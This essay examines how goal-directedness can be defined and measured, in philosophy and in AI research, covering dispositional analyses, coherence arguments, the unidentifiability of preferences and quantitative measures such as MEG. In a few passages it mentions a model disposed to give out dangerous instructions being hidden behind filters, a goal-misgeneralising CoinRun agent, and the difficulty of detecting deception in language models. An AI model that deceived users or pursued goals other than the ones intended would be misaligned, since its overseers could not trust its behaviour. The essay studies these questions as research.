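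For the goal version, Tugby uses a case that Douglas Ehring published in 1984. A bird of prey systematically misses its target, so it generally wounds its prey instead of killing it. If more prey appeared, the bird would pursue it persistently and wound it. Defining the bird's goal by what it would do therefore implies that its goal is to wound, although its real goal is to kill.

The repair fails in these cases because it holds fixed only what is inside the system. The salmon changes the cat, but the boron rods, the shadows and the man who hates styrofoam affect what happens without changing the thing that has, or lacks, the disposition. The bird's case is different because its bad aim may well be a stable feature, so keeping the bird as it is preserves the fault.

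Some of these examples are more convincing than others. We can show that Martin's wire was live by removing the device, and what the cat was after by sending its owner out of the room. But Ehring simply stipulates that the bird's real goal is to kill. If the bird flew off satisfied after every wound, a strict follower of Nagel could deny that killing was ever its goal. If it kept attacking until the prey died, and then stopped, its wider behaviour would show that killing was the goal. So the example is a serious problem for a definition that uses a single conditional, but less of one for a definition based on how the bird would behave across many situations.

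### "Unless something prevents it"

A clause that excludes interference, which causes so much of the trouble, is useful only if we know what counts as an obstacle. Woodfield considered adding such a clause to Braithwaite's definition, so that, roughly, behaviour has a certain goal if it would have ended in that goal had there been no obstacles. We can't list all the obstacles, because there is no end to the things that might come between a cat and a mouse. If we instead define an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome, then, as Tugby explains, the clause means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it.

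This is true of the cat, but also of a brick on the doorstep. The brick would catch the mouse unless something prevented it, because being a brick counts as something that prevents it. A definition that everything satisfies can't distinguish systems that have a goal from systems that don't. I will call this problem the triviality trap.

Appealing to normal conditions leads to the same problem. Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, follows Michael Fara in noting that interference is often normal. Street noise keeps tired people awake, and brakes stop wheels from rolling downhill. If we then specify that we mean normal for something with this disposition, we have assumed what we were trying to define. Kroll quotes an older complaint that such clauses are "fundamentally dodges". *On Two Recent Defenses* reaches the same conclusion about two attempts to rescue the simple analysis. Sungho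 Choi builds the absence of finks and antidotes into the stimulus, and Lars Gundersen relies on standard conditions, but neither gives an independent account of what to exclude.

The trap resembles the complaint that the principle of natural selection is true by definition. In reply, Brandon and Beatty accepted that the general principle had no empirical content of its own and looked for that content in claims about particular populations. In the same way, a researcher can claim that an agent reaches the exit of any maze of up to fifteen squares a side, even if someone blocks one corridor on the way. The claim is specific about the disturbance, and a few hundred runs could refute it. It doesn't define what it is to have a goal, and it doesn't cover larger mazes, but claims of this kind are often enough for people who want to predict an AI system's behaviour.

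### A suitable proportion of cases

In 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed an account that includes cases of interference rather than trying to exclude them. On this account, a thing is disposed to give a response in certain circumstances if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible cases where those circumstances arise. A wine glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the cases where someone strikes it, even though bubble wrap would protect it in others.

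One of their examples, which Kroll adapts, shows why a single conditional isn't enough. A concrete block can withstand any blow from a sledgehammer except one of just the right force on one weak spot. By chance, for the next two seconds, any blow would land on that spot with that force. During those two seconds, the block would shatter if someone struck it, but we wouldn't call it disposed to shatter when struck, because it would survive nearly all possible blows.

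The same can happen with goals. A robot that wanders at random might be one step from its charger, with walls on every other side. It would reach the charger next, but only by luck, and from most other starting places it wouldn't. Plasticity already requires success from more than one starting point, so counting cases naturally extends Braithwaite and Nagel's approach. Counting cases also allows the cat to be after a mouse despite the salmon, since owners rarely bring salmon at that moment.

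Proportions come in degrees, as fragility and goal-directedness seem to. Manley and Wasserman thought this gave their proportional analysis an advantage over analyses that use a single conditional, which is simply true or false. Kroll replies that we can arrange separate dispositions on a scale, from breaking at the lightest tap to breaking only under great force, and analyse each with its own conditional. This is a fair reply about fragility, but anyone who did the same for goals would still have to decide how to order the disturbances a system can overcome.

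Biologists who accept the propensity view of fitness already count cases in much this way. They average over possibilities that include the deer eating one plant and the lightning killing one twin. They don't need to say that a fit plant would leave many seeds "unless something prevented it", because the probability of being eaten is part of its fitness.

Kroll objects that interference can be the norm. A computer's processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many processes, which is why engineers fit it with a heat sink and fans. Anyone able to make such a processor would also know that it needed cooling. So the processor doesn't overheat in nearly all possible cases where it runs under a heavy load, and the analysis implies that it has no disposition to do so. Kroll agrees that the computer with its fans isn't disposed to overheat, but his claim is about the processor.

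The objection applies to AI. If developers put filters around every copy of a model that is disposed to give out dangerous instructions, the model will hardly ever give them out. Anyone who counts only filtered cases will conclude that the model is harmless, even though developers added the filters because it is dangerous. Manley and Wasserman suggested that some cases might count for more than others, so we could give more weight to the unfiltered ones. Kroll cites Troy Cross's reply that this may be no better than appealing to normal conditions, since someone still has to choose the weights.

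Barbara Vetter raised a further difficulty in 2011, which Tugby describes as another worry about triviality. Such a worry might arise from the question of how fully to describe each case. A description that leaves out the bubble wrap doesn't settle whether the glass would break, but a complete description already includes whether it breaks, so the word "would" adds nothing. The analysis then amounts to the claim that the glass breaks in many possible cases. This is a problem for philosophers who hoped to explain dispositions by conditionals. It matters less to a researcher who runs an agent in a thousand mazes, because the researcher only needs to count how often it gets out.

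### Directed powers

Other philosophers have concluded that an account of dispositions shouldn't start from conditionals. On Kroll's theory, for a glass to be disposed to break when struck is just for it to be in a state directed at the end of breaking when struck. Kroll takes this directedness to be a basic feature of the world that can't be defined in other terms. When something activates the disposition, either the glass breaks at once or a process begins that is directed at its breaking and would break it if nothing interfered.

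This last condition looks like another "unless" clause. Kroll replies that a directed process has a particular end point, so we can say what counts as interrupting it without merely listing whatever stops it. He also reverses the usual order of explanation by holding that the glass would break because it is in a directed state, whereas on the simple analysis its fragility consists in the fact that it would break.

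Kroll intends his notion of directedness to be much broader than having a goal, so it covers glasses without implying that they have goals. Tugby applies the theory to goals, arguing that a system is goal-directed when it has powers, or irreducible dispositions, that are plastic and persistent. On this account a thermostat is goal-directed but an electron isn't, although both have powers directed at some end. A system can also fail to reach its goal, because any power can exist without being manifested. The cat's goal is whatever its power is directed towards, even if no mouse ever comes.

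Tugby offers an account of what makes it true that the cat has one goal rather than another, but not a new way to find out which goal it has. He regards behaviour and conditionals as evidence of goal-directedness rather than as what it consists in, so a researcher who accepted his view would still have to run much the same tests on the cat or the AI agent.

Manley and Wasserman replied to Kroll that this primitive directedness is no easier to understand than the dispositions it is supposed to explain, and Tugby takes their complaint seriously. Philosophers of biology had a similar dispute when Williams and Rosenberg proposed leaving fitness undefined, which Sober thought would not guarantee that claims about fitness were empirical. Tugby responds by saying what a power is directed towards. A lump of salt that nobody ever puts in water never dissolves, so it can't be directed towards an actual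 episode of dissolving. He argues that it can instead be directed towards dissolving as a general type, which exists as an abstract object even if nothing ever dissolves. Many philosophers will find such abstract objects harder to accept than the puzzle they are meant to solve.

McKitrick (2017), in *Indirect Directness*, questions Kroll's use of activation. If someone strikes a glass in bubble wrap, it doesn't break, and there may be no process that would have broken it. Kroll says the blow didn't activate the glass's disposition to break. But if activation is just the start of the breaking, Kroll's principle is trivial. If it is a further event between the blow and the breaking, we seem to have no independent evidence of it. We also still don't know why only some blows activate the disposition, which is the original question about finks and antidotes. McKitrick's objection seems right to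 me, so Kroll hasn't clearly avoided triviality.

McKitrick also argues that Kroll's theory produces too many ends. A puddle is disposed to freeze in the cold, evaporate in the heat and dissolve any salt that falls in, so the theory implies that it is directed at a vast number of ends, most of which it couldn't reach together. Tugby's requirement of plasticity and persistence would rule out many of these as goals, since a puddle doesn't compensate for much. The requirement may not help with a language model that will work persistently towards almost any aim a user types in. Tugby discusses a doctor who is physically able to murder but too benevolent to do it, and suggests that the doctor has only a power to acquire the power to murder. We might likewise say that a model has a power to acquire many goals, and has one of them only once it receives an instruction.

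Bird (2025), in his review of *Teleology*, doubts that powers settle the matter, because an ordinary property together with a law of nature could explain everything that Tugby explains by a power. The existence of unreached goals is therefore no evidence that directedness is irreducible. Bird also describes two thermostats of the same design. The printing around the first one's dial has slipped, so it heats the room to 18°C when the pointer is at 20. The second has a correct dial and is set to 18. They have exactly the same powers and would do the same things, yet Bird thinks that only the first is failing to achieve its goal.

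A follower of Nagel would say that both thermostats have the goal of 18°C, and that only the owner of the faulty one has failed to get what he wanted. I think this is the better description for most purposes in AI, where people worry that a system's goal may not be the one its makers had in mind. But people also use "goal" in other senses, and if Bird means what the users of the dial intend, then the goal is not one of the thermostat's dispositions.

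Impossible goals are a problem for almost every definition of goal-directedness. Ehring imagined a man, Smith, whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Smith wouldn't succeed in any physically possible case, so a definition that counts successes implies that he has no such goal, and it is strange to say that he has a power to do what nothing can do. Tugby considers limiting his theory to goals that don't depend on intentions, though he would then need a separate theory for people like Smith. He also suggests that Smith's power might be directed towards a type of event that exists in the abstract but can never occur in our world. Even this wouldn't obviously cover a mathematician trying to prove a false conjecture, since such a proof is logically impossible, and Tugby leaves that case open.

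Even a goal that isn't strictly impossible can cause trouble for this kind of definition. Kroll discusses a woman who sets out from Boston to swim the Atlantic and drowns after an hour. He says she was trying to swim across but wasn't actually swimming across. His theory therefore implies that her swim wasn't directed at the far shore, although reaching it was plainly her goal. We could define her goal by her efforts instead, since she would presumably have corrected her course if a current had carried her north. But many movements would count as corrections towards one place or another, and to pick out the relevant ones we would already have to know where she was trying to go.

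## When is ascribing a goal only a redescription of behaviour?

An observer has to know where the swimmer was going to tell which of her movements were corrections, but may have only her movements to judge that by. Adam Shimi and his co-authors encountered a similar problem in 2021, when they reviewed the literature on goal-directedness in AI. They started from the idea that goals are what goal-directed systems push towards, and pointed out that this is circular until someone says what makes a system goal-directed.

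The circle leads to a goal version of the tautology problem:

1. A system's goal explains its behaviour.
2. A system's goal is whatever its behaviour brings about.
3. Nothing explains itself.

Mills and Beatty answered the charge that fitness only redescribes reproductive success by defining fitness in terms of expected rather than actual offspring. We could likewise define a system's goals by what it would bring about rather than what it does bring about. This helps much less with goals than with fitness, because we can describe any disposition as the pursuit of something.

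### A utility function for a rock

Researchers often represent a goal with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. If a robot's goal is to reach its charger, the function might give 1 to outcomes in which it gets there and 0 to all others. The robot pursues the goal perfectly if no other behaviour open to it would get a higher number, or a higher average number when chance is involved. Mathematically, any outcomes can be given the high numbers.

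Any system has a policy, the rule for what it does in each situation. We can define a utility function that gives 1 each time the system does what its policy specifies and 0 each time it does anything else. Over ten steps the system scores ten, and it would have scored nine or less if it had acted differently at even one step. The system therefore maximises this utility function, whatever its policy is.

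We can construct a utility function that a rock maximises. The rock lies still when untouched and rolls when kicked, so the function gives 1, its maximum value, to each of these responses. We can extend it to any other situation in the same way. If maximising a utility function were enough for having a goal, the rock would have the goal of doing whatever it does.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that giving every outcome the same number gets this result even more easily. Every action is then as good as any other, so whatever a system does is optimal. They observe that such a description makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. The function that rewards the rock's actual behaviour, by contrast, does pick out a single course of action, but nobody can write it down without already knowing what the rock does.

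Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze and then replace the mouse with a stone. Because the stone can only stay still, staying still is the best it can do to get the cheese. The stone has no choices to make, so we can rule this case out by requiring that a system be able to affect the outcome. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. The mouse does choose between left and right, but every choice serves the goal of reaching the black hole equally well, so whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how we describe the outcome.

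### Coherence and goals

The trivial utility function became important in AI safety because of an argument that seemed to show any very intelligent system would pursue goals. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If they start with an apple, three swaps leave them with an apple again and three pence poorer. According to coherence arguments, an agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as though it were maximising the average value of some utility function. A system much more intelligent than us would presumably not make mistakes that we could spot. So it would look to us like a utility maximiser, and people concluded that it would pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones.

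Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the last step doesn't follow. A robot that twitches at random also maximises a utility function, the one that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Like the person with the apple, the traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but they have made no mistake if they wanted a trip to Paris. If coherence is compatible with any behaviour, it can't entail goal-directed behaviour. Shah concluded that the reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals must come from somewhere else, such as what people choose to build, not that these systems would have no goals.

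Grace argues that coherence can make some behaviour more likely, though she accepts that it doesn't logically exclude any. Her main reason is that coherence concerns what happens inside a system as well as its behaviour. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 membership. If something inside the program really does favour saving money, the program has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

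Grace also describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect only the second to drive off once the argument is over. She suspects that systems which resolve such conflicts usually become more goal-directed, because they stop working against themselves. She doesn't know how strong this pressure towards goal-directedness is, and notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

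This is a good reply to Shah if the question is what advanced AI will probably be like. It doesn't defend a behavioural definition of goals, because it assumes that the couple's wishes, or the program's preferences, exist separately from what the car or the program does. Grace is unsure what makes an internal state a preference. In a footnote she suggests that it may depend on whether the state tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This is also a dispositional definition, but it applies to a part of the system.

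### Revealed preference

Economists had the same dispute long before AI systems existed. In the theory of revealed preference, someone who chooses x when they could have had y reveals a preference for x. Their utility function then simply assigns higher numbers to the options they prefer. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that under these definitions people can hardly fail to maximise utility, whether they are selfish or give everything away. Sen called the approach "definitional egoism" and traced objections to it back to the sermons of Joseph Butler in the 1720s. He wrote that a theory is "remarkably mute" if it explains behaviour by preferences and defines those preferences by behaviour.

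Sen conceded that the theory isn't completely empty, because it requires people to choose consistently and observations could show that they don't. If a shopper takes an apple instead of a pear and then promptly takes a pear instead of an apple, no fixed ranking of the two fits both choices. He thought this was hard to test in practice, because people like variety and their tastes change. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it had survived every test, and some who thought it plainly false.

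The shopper's choices are inconsistent only if an apple on Monday is the same option as an apple on Tuesday. If we treat them as different options, the inconsistency disappears, and we can do this with any pair of choices, since no two happen at the same moment. Shah's example of the twitching robot is the extreme case, in which each complete history of the world counts as a separate option. The requirement of consistency therefore rules out any behaviour only after someone has decided which outcomes count as the same. Economists can often decide this by counting goods and money, but nobody has an equally obvious list of what to count for an AI system.

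### The pursuer and the bungler

Revealed preference also assumes that people are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They had in mind an AI system that watches people to learn what they value, and so has to separate their wants from their mistakes.

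Two robots at a junction can illustrate the difficulty. A charger is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. One robot, the pursuer, wants to reach the charger and always takes the option with the highest reward. The other, the bungler, wants to stay away from the charger but always takes the option with the lowest reward.

| | Charger on the left | Charger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer's rewards (left, right) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
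| Pursuer's choice (highest) | Left | Right |
| Bungler's rewards (left, right) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Bungler's choice (lowest) | Left | Right |

Both robots go to the charger every time. We could add a third that doesn't care about anything and follows a fixed rule of turning towards chargers. Moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished "get the coin" from "get to the right-hand end", but moving the charger can't distinguish these three robots. They would do the same thing in every possible situation, so they have the same behavioural dispositions.

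Armstrong and Mindermann state the general result in terms of a planner, which is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner contains all of an agent's rationality and biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. To prove this, they need only choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So even someone who knew everything a person would ever do couldn't rule out any account of what that person wants.

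Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't solve the problem, although it often undermines results of this kind. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The bungler's description is only slightly longer than the pursuer's, because it adds just two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

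Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the sensible one. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy. Once we have the policy, a few more instructions produce the trivial utility function, which rewards the agent for doing what it does. A sensible explanation of human behaviour also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would need many such details.

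The argument about minus signs is a proof, given a computer language in which the basic operations are short. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, supported by examples like the one about chocolate. Even without the conjecture, the proof shows that an observer can't rely on simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer also needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

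Selection that works only on behaviour, whether in evolution or training, can't eliminate bunglers, because the bungler does whatever the pursuer does. Someone who defines goal-directedness purely by behaviour can reply that there is nothing to eliminate. Both robots tend towards the charger, so in Nagel's sense both have the charger as their goal. The reply is fair, and it means the result undermines claims about what a system wants more than claims about where its behaviour leads. But it requires treating every system as competent, which is a mistake in cases like the bird that kept wounding its prey. When a system often misses, we have to decide how much of the failure is due to its lack of skill and how much to our having guessed its goal wrongly.

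We usually have some independent idea of what an animal wants. We know a dog likes food, so we can infer what it believes about an unattended sandwich from what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we lack this advantage with language models, since we are unsure about both their goals and their beliefs. A model that gives a false answer might be trying to mislead the user, or it might be trying to help and have its facts wrong.

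### Why expected outcomes are not enough

The main difference between fitness and goals is that we know what fitness concerns before we observe an organism. Biologists disagree about details, such as whether to count grandchildren as well as offspring, but they know that fitness concerns reproduction. Once they defined fitness by expected rather than actual offspring, an organism's fitness could differ from its reproductive record and could turn out to be low. For example, the twin killed by lightning could still be fit, while a healthy mule isn't fit at all because it is sterile.

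Suppose biologists could instead choose what to count after watching each organism. They could measure the mule's fitness by its expected number of loads carried, and a dead tree's by its expected number of years spent standing still. The expected number could still differ from the actual one, since a mule that fell ill on its first day might have had a high expected number of loads. But every organism would be very fit by the measure chosen for it, so we would learn nothing about an organism from being told that it was fit.

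We really are in this position with goals, because to ascribe a goal we have to work out both which outcome the system is directed at and how strongly. Using expected rather than actual outcomes helps us judge the strength. If we have already decided that a cat is after mice, the nights when bad luck keeps it from catching any don't count as evidence that it is only weakly directed at them. But we can build the trivial utility function from everything a system would do as easily as from what it did, so using expected outcomes doesn't help us identify which outcome the system is directed at.

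Choosing which outcome to count as the goal is also hard. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. We can always add another condition to a goal, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin instead of just winning it. Each addition creates a new candidate goal, and both it and the old one may fit everything the mouse has done.

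### Naming the goal and testing it

Shimi and his co-authors drew five tests for a definition of goal-directedness from the literature. First, it shouldn't count every utility function as a goal. Second, it should let us explain and predict a system by its goal, and the advantage over a mechanical explanation should grow as the system becomes more goal-directed. The other three are that more goal-directed systems should adapt better to new surroundings, take account of consequences further in the future, and reach their goals more efficiently. The test about the distant future comes mainly from worries about AI, and a thermostat would do badly on it. Because the tests come from what writers already believed, a definition that passes them fits the way people use the word, but it may still be a poor guide to which systems are dangerous.

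The trivial utility function fails the first test, and the simplest way to exclude it is to name the goal before looking at the behaviour. This puts us in the biologist's position. If a researcher decides in advance to measure how well systems reach a charger, a rock in the middle of the room will score badly, and so will most robots that twitch at random. The researcher can also compare systems, as biologists compare moths.

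If researchers name the goal first, they will find only goals that somebody thought of, and a low score won't show what goal the system has instead. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, for example, that alone didn't show whether its goal was to reach the right-hand end or the wall. Naming the goal first also doesn't exclude every trivial case, because the rock will still pass a test for the goal of lying still.

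We can also require an ascribed goal to predict behaviour correctly in new situations. A utility function compiled from a system's record assigns 1 to what the system did in the situations it has met, and doesn't cover any others. "It gets to the right-hand end" also predicts what the agent will do in levels it has never seen. That prediction can be wrong, and when it is right we learn something that wasn't in the record. We value "this coin has a propensity of 0.7 to land heads" over a list of past tosses for the same reason.

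Ascribing a goal is more than a redescription when it lets us predict behaviour better than a mechanical description does, or about as well with much less work. For example, we can predict that a chess program will beat a beginner without knowing which moves it will make. We could also predict what a rock will do in new situations by saying that it "wants to be lower down", but gravity lets us predict this at least as well and as easily.

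Jørgensen and colleagues formalise part of this demand by counting something as a non-trivial agent only if its policy, and not merely its action, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms in the model. A thermostat with the fixed rule "heat below 20°C" would fail, because it would keep to that rule even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, and the rock would fail too. A system that learned the opposite rule after the rewiring would pass. But the definition also needs a named goal, because if we credit a system with indifference to every outcome, any change in its policy, for any reason, satisfies the condition.

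Predictions usually depend on an assumption about the system's skill, so a failed prediction may mean that the system has a different goal or that it lacked the skill to achieve the ascribed one. Predictions can also never distinguish the pursuer from the bungler, since both would pass exactly the same tests. That may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know where a robot will go.

### Simple and natural goals

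Many people first object that the trivial utility function is too complicated to be a goal. Listing every twitch of a robot in every situation would take an enormous table, while "reach the charger" takes three words. A preference for short descriptions does help us avoid ascribing a goal to a robot that twitches at random, because its behaviour has no short description of any kind.

Appealing to simplicity helps less with orderly systems. Suppose a short program controls a robot that always finds the charger. We can write the trivial function as "1 for doing what this program does", which is hardly longer than the program. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann found the trivial function among the simplest explanations. The rock's supposed goal of lying still is even simpler. Such goals seem wrong because they concern the system's own actions, not because they are complex.

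We could therefore allow only goals about the state of the world at a given time, such as the robot's being at the charger. This rules out the twitching robot's utility function, which depended on the whole history of its movements. But it also rules out goals that people obviously have. The traveller to Paris starts and finishes at home, and someone who wants to keep a promise cares about the past. And it still lets us ascribe a goal to a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, since being at the bottom is a state of the world.

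A looser rule would allow any goal that seems natural to us, such as food, money or winning. This is probably how people judge each other, and it works because people have much in common. An AI system may use different categories from ours. Most people would have thought reaching the right-hand end of the level an unlikely goal for the CoinRun agent, and a trained system might pursue something for which we have no word. If we considered only natural goals, we would ascribe the nearest familiar one to the system, and our predictions would be wrong wherever that goal required different behaviour from the one it was pursuing.

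Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The choice of model depends on the researcher, but once someone has named a goal and a set of situations, how well that goal predicts the system's behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Fitness is similar. A moth has a fitness only relative to an environment, but how many dark moths the birds eat in that environment is a matter of fact.

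### Looking for a mechanism

The remaining remedy is to require independent evidence of a mechanism inside the system. Of the four remedies, only this one can distinguish the pursuer from the bungler. Suppose engineers find the part of each robot that stores its rewards and rewrite it so that reaching the door has the highest reward. The pursuer will now go to the door, the bungler will avoid it, and the creature of habit will keep going to the charger.

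*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats a goal as a mental representation that controls rational behaviour, which distinguishes it from a desire that someone never acts on and from a habit that may not be rational. These representations can combine. A person who has the goals of running the Boston marathon and avoiding injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured, and will train differently as a result. A rock that "wants" to lie still and "wants" to roll when kicked has no such representations to combine.

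The drawback is that we no longer define goal-directedness by behaviour alone, so two systems that would always act alike could differ in whether they have a goal. The creature of habit would have none, although it reaches the charger as reliably as the pursuer and would be as much of a threat to anyone who wanted to keep away from the charger. The requirement also assumes that a system has a distinct part that stores its goal, but in a large neural network the relevant information may be spread over many parts that also do other things.

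Researchers still have to recognise the mechanism. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method that trains a classifier on the internal states of AI models, some of which had learned from sparse rewards and others from frequent ones. The method treats sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. If that assumption is wrong, the classifier will have learned to detect something else. The engineers with the robots had better evidence, because they changed a part and watched where each robot went. But they identified that part as the store of rewards by what it would make the robot do, which is again a disposition. A biologist studying moths has an easier task, because she already knows that wing colour matters to her only if it affects the moths' survival or reproduction.

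## How do researchers measure goal-directedness in AI systems?

Most researchers who measure goal-directedness study a system's behaviour rather than its internal workings. One approach measures how well a goal predicts what the system does. Another measures how much of its ability the system uses in pursuing a goal that somebody has given it. The two can give different results. For example, a novice at chess who thinks hard about every move uses all his ability, but the goal of winning may predict his moves hardly better than chance. If a grandmaster beats him without concentrating, the goal predicts her moves well even though she uses little of her ability.

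### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics and our knowledge of how it is built, or we can treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do to get what it wants. Physics is better for a falling stone. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". For AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, a mechanical description of the network that picks moves would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

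To turn this into a calculation, they called a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. An observer who thinks the two equally likely at first can then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agents the observer has in mind, and D is the same average for devices.

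They tested this on a triangle that an experimenter steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their own last move and to whatever was in the square ahead, which allows more than a hundred trillion rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one.

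The triangle also took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. The odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to one, much higher than for the direct trip to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy journey there was difficult to explain as a series of reflexes. The calculation therefore measures how strong the evidence for some goal is, not how efficiently or single-mindedly the system pursues it.

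The result also depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching the first. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have called the triangle a device, but one who allowed occasional changes would have been almost certain it was an agent. The trivial utility function isn't a problem in this experiment because it isn't one of the four goals.

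Orseau and colleagues considered replacing these short lists with every possible computer program, giving shorter programs more weight. One of those programs takes a goal and calculates the best way to reach it. A description of an agent as a device would then never be much longer than that program, so the distinction between agents and devices would become much weaker. They suggested also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Armstrong and Mindermann had met a similar difficulty when they found that we can't infer a system's goals from the length of a description.

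### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which gives a degree instead of a probability. It compares how well we can predict a system's behavior from a goal with how well we could predict it by guessing at random.

A goal by itself doesn't predict much, because we also need to know how good the system is at pursuing it. An observer who assumed perfection would be refuted by the first mistake. MEG therefore considers every average level of success that a system could have. For each level, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) It then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour:

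MEG = the maximum over q of the average of [ln q(a) − ln(1/n)]

In this formula, q is one of the predicting policies, q(a) is the probability it assigned to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions available. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the differences. The result is in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best predicting policy also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.22 and the logarithm of 0.2 is −1.61, so the average is:

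(0.8 × −0.22) + (0.2 × −1.61) = −0.50

Random guessing gives each move a probability of one half, and the logarithm of one half is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69), or about 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, because we can predict its moves with certainty and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

These numbers measure the strength of evidence. If the first mouse goes to the cheese on eight nights out of ten, that record is about seven times as likely under the goal-based prediction as under random guessing. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, a ten-night record would be about a thousand times as likely under the goal-based prediction as under random guessing.

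MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three properties they wanted. The first is scale invariance, which means that doubling all the numbers in a utility function, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the score. The scale of those numbers is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A simpler method, which puts the utility function straight into a standard formula for predicting choices, lacks this property. Doubling the value of the cheese would improve its prediction of the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour hasn't changed.

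The score is also the same if we multiply the utility function by a negative number. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 with respect to cheese, just like the mouse that usually goes to it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That would separate mice that approach cheese from mice that avoid it, but not the pursuer from the bungler, since both robots go to the charger. MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's effect on an outcome is an accident, but not whether the system wants that outcome.

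Second, the score ranges from 0 for random behaviour to a maximum equal to the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two moves and 13.9 for ten choices between four. A mediocre performance in a large maze can therefore score higher than a perfect one in the corridor, so we can't directly compare scores from tasks of different sizes.

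The third property is that a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. Even a mouse that always comes out before rain isn't directed at making it rain.

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can choose the features of the world that might matter, score the system's goal-directedness for each utility function over those features, and take the highest score. If the features include the system's own actions, every system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score, because one of the utility functions trivially rewards whatever the rule prescribes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the actions out. They say, for example, that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would tell us little.

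They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the nearer one. This helps researchers study long-term goals, because they don't have to wait until next week to find evidence of a goal about next week.

Unlike Orseau and colleagues' method, MEG doesn't compare the goal-based explanation with a mechanical one. A mouse with a fixed reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese gets the full 0.69, although "it turns towards the smell" is as short as "it wants the cheese" and predicts the same moves. A high score is good evidence that the behaviour isn't random, but not that explaining it requires a goal.

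### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard test definitions like MEG with several awkward cases. In one, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. No strategy can get it cheese, so wandering at random works as well as any other, and the mouse might seem perfectly directed at cheese.

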